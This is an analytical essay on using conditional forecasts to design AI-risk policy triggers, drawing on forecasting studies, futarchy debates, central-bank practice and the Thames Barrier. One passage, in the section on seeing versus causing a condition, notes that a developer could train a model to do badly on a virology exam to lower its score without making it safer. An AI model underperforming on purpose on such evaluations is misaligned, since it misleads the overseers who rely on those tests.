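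Good general forecasting records don't show whether forecasts that depend on rare conditions are accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts broadly matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Such resolved questions can show that events a crowd gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but few of them involve conditions that seldom occur.

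Pairs of conditional forecasts are also hard to evaluate because only one of the two, either the forecast for X or the forecast for "not X", can be scored. If X is rare, the scored forecast is almost always the one for "not X". If X is the arrival of a dangerous capability, a forecaster can therefore have an excellent record without ever being scored on a forecast that assumes the capability exists.

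### What an answer is worth

Forecasters can't build a track record on every condition, so they need a way to choose which ones deserve attention. One measure is the value of information, which in its simplest form is how far a forecaster expects her probability of the outcome to move when she learns whether the condition was met.

Consider again the official who gives a capability a 0.4 chance of arriving by 2028 and puts the risk of harm at 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. Her overall forecast is 0.046. News that the capability had arrived would raise it by 0.054, and news that it had not would lower it by 0.036. The expected movement is

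0.4 × 0.054 + 0.6 × 0.036 = 0.0432,

almost as large as the forecast itself. For her sceptical colleague, who gives the capability a 0.1 chance, the figure is 0.0162. They agree completely about what the capability would mean, yet the question is worth nearly three times as much to her, because she thinks a surprise in either direction is more likely.

A government cares more about whether the news would change what it does. Let the harm cost $1 billion and let some response halve its probability. The response then saves an expected $50 million if the capability arrives, $5 million if it doesn't, and $23 million if the official has to choose without knowing. If she can wait for the answer and still respond in time, waiting is worth the following:

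| Cost of the response | Choice without knowing | Choice after learning X | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Respond | Respond either way | Nothing |
| $30 million | Do nothing | Respond only if the capability arrives | 0.4 × ($50m − $30m) = $8 million |
| $60 million | Do nothing | Do nothing either way | Nothing |

Her forecast changes by the same amount in all three rows. She gains from a trigger only in the middle row, where $8 million is also the most she should pay for evaluations that would reliably detect the capability. The $4 million safeguard is worth having today, so tying it to a condition would only delay it. A trigger can measure the right thing at the right time and still be pointless, because the response was either worth making anyway or never worth making. This is a separate reason for caution from the usual worry that triggers will fire late.

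### The conditional-trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study by McCaslin and colleagues between May 2022 and October 2023 to see whether interviews could produce more informative questions about AI than the ones people were already forecasting. The final outcome being forecast was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction, then described a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of appearing, and the interviewee estimated the risk of extinction if it did. The researchers offered a $1,000 prize for questions that turned out to be among the most valuable. Most of the signs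 were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had appeared, so a separate team rewrote them as 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers kept 13 questions for a longer survey, in which the same eight spent around 20 minutes on each question and 11 experts each answered a few. The 13 included two popular questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, for comparison. A supplementary survey added more popular questions and two interview questions that had not been selected at first.

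To compare questions, the researchers used a version of the value of information based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability differs from another. If an answer moves a forecaster from p to r, the divergence is

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

They averaged this over the two possible answers, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thought it was, and divided by the highest value possible for any question. The result is the share of her uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. By this measure, the official's question about the capability would remove about 12% of her uncertainty about harm.

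No question in the study came close to that for the superforecasters as a group. The table gives their average answers for six of the questions, with the two popular ones at the bottom.

| Question | Chance of happening | Risk of extinction if it happens, relative to before | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectually, by 2050 | 6% | 23 times | 6.34% |
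| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or the internet, by 2030 | 16% | 13 times | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 times | 1.68% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be cheap and practical, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 times | 1.37% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030 | 43% | 1.1 times | 0.27% |
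| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 53% | 1.0 times | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

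The average across questions is more trustworthy than the ranking of any one question. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The question in the second row of the table ranks that high because of one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. Half of that person's total risk came from cases in which the event occurred, and the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. Three of the others would not have changed their estimates at all. The one-minute screening round was also a poor guide, at least to the experts' views, which the researchers had estimated by asking colleagues who knew the experts well. A question picked at random from the bottom half of that round came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

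The last two rows are the most awkward for anyone choosing triggers, because superforecasters thought both milestones in AI capability quite likely but almost uninformative. They found events in which AI had already done great harm the most informative, but an event that kills a million people comes too late to serve as an early warning. The pathogen question is the best compromise in the table because it concerns the means of causing harm, and superforecasters agreed more about its value than about that of the other questions.

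The experts differed even on that question, and on average would have lowered their estimate of extinction risk slightly if the pathogen panel gave its warning. The two groups also moved in opposite directions when asked to suppose that no AI with general abilities and good safety results would exist by 2070. The superforecasters became less worried and the experts more worried, possibly because the superforecasters pictured a world without very powerful AI and the experts pictured one with only dangerous AI. Only about half a dozen experts answered each of these questions, so the averages could be noise. But people who attach opposite meanings to a condition won't agree on what should follow from it, and asking for forecasts is an easy way to find such disagreements before anyone writes the condition into a rule.

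The superforecasters' baseline was not very stable either. In early 2024, seven of them worked through all 16 combinations of four leading questions, and their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% for the eight in July 2023. Most of the change came from two people, who had each raised their estimate about fourfold. They may have changed their minds because of developments in AI, or because the exercise made them spell out how a catastrophe could happen.

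### Biological risk, with conditions close at hand

The 2025 study by Williams and colleagues used the same basic method to forecast an outcome a few years away. The 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium in engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46, 78% had doctorates and 27 had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They and the 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic first without any condition and then under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability.

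Most of the scenarios were possible test results as of the first quarter of 2026. Several other capabilities raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%, about as much as matching the virologists did. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

For the questions about safeguards, participants supposed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The package of safeguards combined measures against jailbreaking, a screening law and a requirement that companies keep the weights of frontier models private (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it and remove its protections). In both cases, the package brought the experts' median estimate of the risk back close to the baseline. In the 50% case, the estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, though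 that fraction is only a rough guide.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar level of risk using a different method, a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also lets them plan an attack. In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians. The agreement between the two studies is weak evidence that the order of magnitude is right, because both rely heavily on the judgement of people from a small field who have read the same case histories.

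Most of the experts in the 2025 study expected the capabilities they considered to arrive between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, models had met the virology condition. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that they had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

If the study had asked only for dates, this would have refuted most of it within months. It did not refute the conditional forecasts, which became more useful because their condition had been met and officials only had to ask whether they believed the 1.5%. But the panel's five-year error about when AI would pass the exam is a reason to believe that figure less. The panel may not have known what current models were like, and could have been equally wrong about what passing the exam would mean.

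### Pairing the condition with a test

The exam showed that the condition had been met. Many conditions in AI forecasting, such as "AI reaches parity with human intelligence", are ones analysts could argue about for years. Forecasters who tie a condition to a planned test also know roughly when it will resolve, which avoids some of the scoring problems described above.

The Active Site trial of novices in the laboratory shows what else can be learned this way. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known, so they could score forecasts of the trial itself. The people who knew most about viruses did worst:

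| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The differences between groups of forecasters are noisy, and a single trial can't show that superforecasters are generally better at this kind of forecasting. Only about five people succeeded in one group of the trial and four in the other, so it could have detected a fivefold benefit from AI but would probably have missed a modest one.

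Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk for different results of a repeat trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success would therefore raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

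These answers can be checked without waiting for an epidemic. If someone repeats the trial and half the novices succeed, the same forecasters should raise their forecasts to about 1.3%. Those who stay at 0.3% will need to explain what has changed or why they didn't mean what they said. McCaslin and colleagues want to run this check on their own forecasters as questions resolve in 2030. The check tests only whether people react to evidence as they said they would, so a forecaster could pass it and still be wrong about the danger. But it is quite useful for an if-then commitment, which assumes that people will still take the threshold seriously after a model has crossed it.

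Forecasters also disagreed much less about the outbreak risk in the second survey, after they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. In the first survey, the middle half of their forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. In the institute's earlier tournament on threats to humanity, argument alone had not narrowed forecasters' disagreements. The trial may have done so because it gave them a fact, but seeing a group's answers can also bring people's forecasts closer together, whether or not the group is right.

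### How accurate forecasters are now

Most evidence about forecasting accuracy comes from questions without conditions. AI systems have caught up, or very nearly caught up, with the best human forecasters on those questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions about future events. In October 2025 superforecasters led clearly, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, which has models break a question into parts, search for recent information and pool several forecasts. It was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster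 on the half of the benchmark taken from prediction platforms, where questions often call for judgement about one-off events. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on the other half, which covers statistical series such as share prices.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with human performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

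On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and a forecaster who copied it would do well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether anyone had improved on the price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore partly reflect skill at staying close to the market price, which doesn't help with a conditional question that has no market.

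Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having humans and bots answer the same new questions in its FutureEval contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

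AI systems have been tested much less on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that they tried AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A new benchmark should make this clearer within months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts from AI, although nobody has properly measured how good AI is at making them.

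AI removes some practical obstacles. An AI forecaster doesn't need a refund when a condition isn't met, and it can work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no events, which would exhaust a human panel. But it has as much trouble as human forecasters building a track record on rare conditions, because few of those forecasts can be scored.

One way around this is to forecast worlds that researchers can run again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. A forecaster reads a description of a game in progress and predicts what will happen, then the researchers let the game continue. They can also run two copies that differ in a single change, so that both forecasts in a conditional pair can be scored. A second paper with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), describes a larger version for testing 24 models.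 The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then continued each one from that point 1,000 times, to turn 210. A condition with a 2% chance will occur in about 20 of a game's 1,000 runs, enough for a rough estimate of what usually follows.

Alexander grants that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional questions should differ between the two. One possible reason is that a game's rules stay the same in every replay, so a model that has learned them can predict the consequences of a condition it has never seen. The experts asked about AI and epidemics had no such rules to use.

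## Seeing a condition versus causing it

Researchers who replay a strategy game with one thing changed can see what the change causes. Officials can't replay the world, so they mostly learn about a condition by watching what happens when it occurs. These observations can show that the condition predicts an outcome, but not that creating the condition would cause the outcome.

People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. A life insurer could use that figure as it stands, because it only needs to know who is likely to die. The figure is much less useful to someone deciding whether to take vitamin D pills. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and that randomised trials suggest the pills might slightly reduce the risk of death.

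The insurer is asking about an observation, and the person with the pills is asking about an intervention. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that someone observes X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two probabilities are equal if whatever determines X is otherwise unrelated to Y, as when a coin toss decides it.

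### A pause that seems to cause harm

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pause AI development, and the world is either dangerous or safe. The government has secret evidence about which it is, so it usually pauses if the world is dangerous and rarely if it is safe.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a pause | 0.8 | 0.1 |
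| Probability of harm without a pause | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Probability of harm with a pause | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A pause halves the risk in both worlds. Now take an observer who can see whether the government pauses but not which world it is in. A pause occurs with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and 0.16 of that comes from the dangerous world. So

P(harm | pause) = (0.16 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.01) / 0.24 = 0.17,

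P(harm | no pause) = (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.02) / 0.76 ≈ 0.045.

Harm is nearly four times as likely after a pause as without one. Both probabilities are correct, and the observer should use them. Before any news, the observer puts the risk of harm at 7.5%, and a headline announcing a pause is a good reason to raise that estimate to 17%.

To find out what the pause does, we have to leave the two worlds at their original probabilities:

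P(harm | do(pause)) = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.058,

P(harm | do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116.

The two calculations differ only in the probability they use for the dangerous world. Learning of a pause raises that probability from 0.2 to two-thirds, because governments pause more often in dangerous worlds. Imposing a pause leaves it at 0.2, because pausing doesn't make AI dangerous.

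Forecasting surveys can have the same problem. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' median estimate of epidemic risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed safeguards were in place. That fall measures the effect of the safeguards only if the experts imagined someone adding them to an otherwise unchanged world. An expert who thought governments pass DNA-screening laws only after a bad scare would have given a higher figure. The ambiguity goes away if the question states why the condition holds.

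A capability condition can mislead in the other direction. Because a model's score on the virology exam is evidence of danger rather than a cause of it, a developer could lower the score by training the model to do badly on the exam, without making the model any safer.

### Choosing policies by conditional markets

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs* (Robin Hanson, 2013) proposes a form of government called futarchy. Voters would say what they want, their representatives would measure how well the nation was doing by that standard, and speculators would bet on which policies would improve it. Each proposal would have two conditional markets, one on national welfare if the government adopts the policy and one on welfare if it doesn't. The government would adopt the policy if the first price was higher.

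Suppose speculators trade a contract that pays $1 if harm occurs. In the pause example, it would cost 17 cents in the market conditional on a pause and 4.5 cents in the market conditional on no pause. A government that followed those prices would reject a policy that halves the risk. The traders' forecasts would be correct, but their prices would combine the effect of the pause with what a pause reveals about the government's secret evidence.

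Dynomight's main example is Elon Musk's job at Tesla. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would probably be true, and she might go on to damage the company. Traders could then expect a lower share price if she fires Musk, even though they think firing him would by itself raise the price.

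Hanson has discussed this problem in talks since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that it arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't contain, and that it is rarely large enough to reverse the advice. One remedy is to let insiders trade. If officials who had seen the secret evidence could trade on it, prices should move to about 25 cents with a pause and 50 cents without one in the dangerous world, and to 1 and 2 cents in the safe one. In both worlds, traders would correctly rate the pause as less risky.

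Another remedy is to let prices alone settle the decision, so that nobody's private motives or evidence can affect it. Dynomight challenges this with an example of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. When the market closes, the coin whose contract has the higher price is flipped, and that contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Holders of the other contract get their money back.

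Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B is the better purchase if traders will learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, B will be flipped and the holder will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, B won't be flipped and the holder will get a refund. Anyone who buys below $1 can therefore make a profit without risking a loss. A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, and traders pushed coin B to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article calls the set-up artificial, since real decisions seldom come with known odds and a set time when the truth will be revealed.

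Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result and attributes it to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. In the Manifold market, the prices were sound by the close, when the truth about coin B was already known. A government could therefore announce the time of its decision shortly beforehand and use only the prices from between the announcement and the decision.

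Dynomight has a harder version, in which a daily random draw is equally likely to close the market or to reveal the truth about coin B. Now nobody knows which will come first. If U is the fair price of B's contract, then

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U), so U ≈ 0.74.

The first half covers the case where the market closes first and someone flips B without knowing what it is. The second covers the case where the truth comes first, and 0.41 × U is the expected refund. Coin B trades at 74 cents against 60 for coin A until the moment of decision. Hanson agrees that acting on those prices would be a mistake. He suggests opening a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. This should work for a board that controls its own calendar. It would be harder to use for AI, where a worrying test result can arrive any day and may itself force the decision.

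Dynomight proves that no payout rule can make traders bid what they believe as long as a low price cancels all bets. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the bets stand but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Both get the same refund if the bets are cancelled, so both will pay the same price, and that price won't reflect their disagreement.

Deciding some cases at random solves the problem. Hanson gives the example of a government that rolls two dice and, if both come up one, flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders would bet only on what happens in those cases. The coin flip doesn't depend on the danger, so in the pause example the prices would be 5.8 and 11.6 cents, exactly the causal figures. The government could then use the prices in all the other cases, which it decides deliberately. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a random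 decision in only 0.1% of cases, with refunds in the rest. To keep traders interested, a sponsor who would normally put $10,000 into a market would have to offer $10 million, but would pay it out only one time in a thousand and could insure against that. A reader of the post pointed out that people can randomise only their own decisions. This limit matters for AI because the United States could not use the method to learn what would happen if China paused.

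Few governments would impose a pause by rolling dice. Hanson therefore suggests a cheaper rule, which is to go ahead with most of the changes the market favours but to reject 5% of them at random. Applied to the pauses in the example, it works only with one addition. When this government wants to pause, the world is dangerous two times out of three, so a randomly rejected pause leads to harm with probability

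2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.34,

against 0.17 when the pause goes ahead. That comparison correctly shows that the pause halves the risk. But traders need a separate contract for the random rejections. If the market lumped them together with every other case of no pause, the price would be about 5 cents and as misleading as before. The experiment also has a cost, since it would raise the overall risk of harm from about 7.5% to 7.7%.

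Random decisions also give forecasters a reason to be honest. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market rates as more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A 60% and B 80%. An expert thinks A's figure should be 70% and B's is right. She earns money only by correcting a wrong price, and only if the manager hires that developer. She can therefore profit by raising A to 70% and pushing B below that, so that the manager hires A. They prove that a market can reward honest forecasts of every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. One way is to divide each expert's score by that chance. Scores for an option with a 1% chance would then be multiplied by 100, and the sponsor's possible losses grow without limit as the chance approaches zero.

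### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a further difficulty, known as the Lucas critique. A relation that held in past data may fail once a government bases its policy on it, because people change their behaviour when they expect the new policy. The usual example is the past link between high inflation and low unemployment. When governments tolerated more inflation to create jobs, workers and firms came to expect it, and most of the gain in employment disappeared.

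The pause calculation treated the four probabilities of harm as fixed, but a standing rule might change them. If developers knew that certain test results would lead to a pause, they might rush to finish training first, move abroad or make the results look better. A surprise pause might therefore halve the risk while an expected one reduced it much less. Even a perfect experiment on a single pause would not measure the effect of a standing rule.

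A trigger that works can also remove the evidence for it. Goodhart (2005), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, describes a version of this problem from work by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford. If investors expect a central bank to fully offset every shock to inflation, their inflation forecast always equals the bank's target, so the bank learns nothing about the shocks from it. Similarly, suppose that a model matching the virologists really would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that governments always respond with safeguards that bring it back to 0.3%. Anyone who later examined the record would find that the test result did not predict epidemics, and might then drop the safeguards.

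The 1.5% forecast would have been right all along if it referred to the risk without new safeguards. Forecasts of AI risk rarely state what response they assume, while central banks have to state this in their forecasts.

### Interest-rate paths

A central bank forecasts inflation to set interest rates, but inflation depends on interest rates. The forecast must therefore assume a path for the bank's own future decisions. Goodhart compares three such assumptions. Suppose the target is 2%, inflation will be 3% in two years if rates don't change, and each percentage point added to rates lowers inflation by half a point.

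| Assumed path | Rise in rates | Inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 3% |
| Implied by market prices | 1 point | 2.5% |
| Chosen by the bank | 2 points | 2% |

The three forecasts come from identical beliefs about the economy. They differ only in what they assume the bank will do.

A constant-rate forecast shows where inflation will go if the bank leaves interest rates alone, so a forecast of 3% is a clear signal to raise them. Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, liked this discipline because his colleagues disliked publishing a forecast that missed the target two years ahead, so they acted at once. But people seldom expect rates to stay constant, and a bank can end up hinting at rises while publishing a forecast that assumes none. Beyond two years, the Bank's simulations also became nonsensical unless they let rates respond to inflation.

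The Bank switched its emphasis to the market-implied path in August 2004. The committee didn't have to agree on a path or commit itself to one, but the forecast now included the traders' guess about its response. In the table, half the problem therefore seems to have gone before the bank has done anything. Goodhart calls the exercise "incestuous", because traders guess what the bank will do and the bank then sets rates partly on their guess. Publishing the forecast can also move the market, which can put the forecast out of date immediately, as The Herald explains. Goodhart also found that market prices predicted the Bank's rate more than a year ahead less well than assuming no change.

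If the bank chooses its own path, it will normally choose one that returns inflation to target, so the forecast will be close to 2% almost by construction. Of the three options, this is the closest to an ordinary unconditional forecast. But readers have to look at the rate path to see how serious the inflation problem is. Committees also struggle to agree on a path, and many central bankers fear that the public will take it for a promise, a worry that also applies to forward guidance. New Zealand did this first, and Norway and Sweden had followed by the time Goodhart published a later version of the article in 2009. Bernanke's 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England recommended that the committee put less weight on the forecast based on market prices, but left open whether it should publish its own path. The Bank was still using the market-implied path in January 2026, according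 to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

On November 4, 2026, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised its rate to 4%. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projects that inflation will reach about 5% by the middle of 2027 and then fall, partly because rates are high enough to hold it down. Cutting rates because inflation is projected to fall would remove one of the causes of the fall. People can make the same mistake with AI. A forecaster may put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% because she expects companies to add safeguards in time. If a legislator then cites her figure to show that safeguards are unnecessary, he is using a forecast that depends on them.

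### Which decisions need the causal figure

P(Y | X) is enough for a warning. When a model matches top virologists on a test, an official can use the score to judge whether the danger is greater than she thought, even though the score itself causes no harm. P(Y | X) is also enough for deciding which developers to inspect first or for setting an insurance premium. These uses require only that the relation between X and Y still holds under current policy.

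Choosing a response requires the causal quantity. If X is the observed capability and Z a proposed safeguard, the official has to compare

P(harm | X, do(Z)) with P(harm | X, do(not Z)).

She observes X and decides on Z. Bernanke's review likewise describes choosing interest rates as comparing the likely outcomes of alternative policies. In the pause example, a government with conclusive evidence that it is in the dangerous world should compare 25% with 50%. The 17% and 4.5% figures are for outsiders who want to know how worried to be.

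A conditional policy relies on the claim that X predicts Y, which is about observation, and the claim that Z reduces Y, which is about intervention and is harder to establish. The Active Site trial gives causal evidence about one step, because the organisers decided which novices could use language models. Nobody has run a comparable trial of a pause or a worldwide screening law, so estimates of their effects depend on forecasters' understanding of how each would work.

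## The parts of a policy trigger

To act on a conditional forecast, a government has to turn it into a trigger, a rule fixed in advance that requires a particular response when an indicator crosses a threshold. The rule also has to specify how good the evidence must be, who declares that the threshold has been crossed, how soon the response is due and when it may end.

London's flood defences provide a real example. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in the east of the city. The Environment Agency, which runs it, closes the gates when it forecasts a tide high enough to spill over the river walls upstream. Such tides will become more common as the sea rises, and frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. The agency therefore wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer, as Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers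 tool*. Higher walls upstream would help, because the agency could then let higher tides through. Here is that trigger next to an invented one for AI:

| Part | Thames Barrier | Invented AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Closures per year | Longest cyberattack a model can carry out alone, in hours of expert work |
| Threshold | An average of 50 | 40 hours |
| Standard of evidence | Simulations of future closures | An outside tester's best estimate |
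| Who declares it met | The Environment Agency, at regular reviews | The outside tester |
| Response | Raise the walls upstream | Add safeguards against misuse |
| Deadline | 2050 | Four months after the declaration |
| Release | The agency may set a later date if projections of sea level fall | The tester finds that defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit |

The standard of evidence can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and tests show only that a model's true level is between 25 and 60. The model needs no new safeguards if the rule requires proof that it is above the threshold, but it does need them if the rule requires proof that it is below. If the rule gives only the number 40, people will have to argue about models in this grey zone after the results are in, when they know who will lose by each answer.

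### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger leads to a response without any further decision, while a discretionary trigger only obliges someone to decide. Closing the Thames Barrier is nearly automatic, since staff compare a forecast with a closure rule. Replacing it is discretionary. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency will choose among seven options by 2040, after weighing costs, benefits, environmental effects and technical problems.

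This division makes sense for floods. An unnecessary closure delays some ships and uses up maintenance time, but the gates open again after the tide. An unnecessary new barrier would waste billions of pounds. In general, the cheaper and more reversible a response is, the less useful it is to review the decision again before acting.

But discretion slows the response and gives those who would bear its burden a chance to argue that this case is different. One compromise is a default, under which the response begins on a set date unless a named official stops it and publishes the reasons. Officials can still correct a mistaken trigger, but they can't cancel the response by doing nothing.

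### The timing condition

The response has to be ready within the lead time, so the delays for testing, deciding and implementing must add up to no more than that:

time between tests + time to analyse and decide + time to implement ≤ lead time.

Suppose the tester examines models every three months and needs one month to analyse the results, and the developer needs four months to build the safeguards. The safeguards could then take eight months to arrive after a model crosses the threshold, because it may cross the day after a test. If the lead time is six months, the safeguards could be two months too late.

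Monthly tests would solve the problem, since 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. So would building half of the safeguards beforehand. Otherwise the trigger has to fire two months sooner, which means a lower threshold. If the indicator doubles every four months, the new threshold is

2^(−2/4) ≈ 0.71

times the old one, or about 28 hours instead of 40.

That correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the doubling time. Suppose progress speeds up and the indicator doubles every two months. If harm becomes possible at a fixed level of the indicator, the lead time also halves, to three months. The safeguards are then five months late, and the threshold has to be 2^(−5/2) ≈ 0.18 times the original, or about seven hours. The threshold therefore still depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, even though the rule doesn't specify when the capability will arrive.

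### How much evidence is enough

Officials can make two kinds of mistake. They can respond to a danger that isn't there, at a cost F, or fail to respond to one that is, at a cost M. If the probability of danger is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F from false alarms, and not responding has an expected cost of pM from misses. Responding is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

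If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then F = 1 and M = 50, and the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%, so proof of danger is too high a standard. An official who insists on being 95% sure before acting is behaving as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss.

The formula doesn't always favour early action. A long halt to AI development might do enough harm to make F 10 rather than 1, which raises the cutoff to 17%. F should also include the damage that false alarms do to later warnings. When the probability is 2%, about 49 out of 50 responses will be false alarms, and the public may stop listening long before the fiftieth. This is another reason to prefer responses with a low F at low thresholds and to keep those with a high F for stronger evidence.

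The Environment Agency faces the same trade-off with the tides. It allows for forecasting error when deciding whether to close the barrier, so it sometimes closes it for tides that turn out to be harmless, and these closures count towards the average of 50. Changing the closure rule would reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, whereas better forecasts would reduce both. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring, explains that the planners are relying on forecasts accurate to within 0.2 metres for every high tide by 2040. The agency had achieved this for almost all high tides in the previous five years. If forecasts don't improve enough, the walls upstream may have to be raised sooner.

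### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 500, and the dangerous condition has a 0.3 chance of arising. Building the safeguard now is better than never building it, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 500 = 150. Officials could also wait and build it only if a trigger fires.

If the condition arises, the trigger might fail to fire, or fire too late to help. With a failure rate of 0.1, waiting costs

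0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500) = 17.7,

which is worse than paying 10 now. With a failure rate of 0.02, it costs

0.3 × (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 500) = 5.94,

and waiting is better. The two are equal at a failure rate of about 4.8%. False alarms hardly affect the result, since even a 10% chance of one when the condition doesn't arise would add only 0.7 to the cost of waiting.

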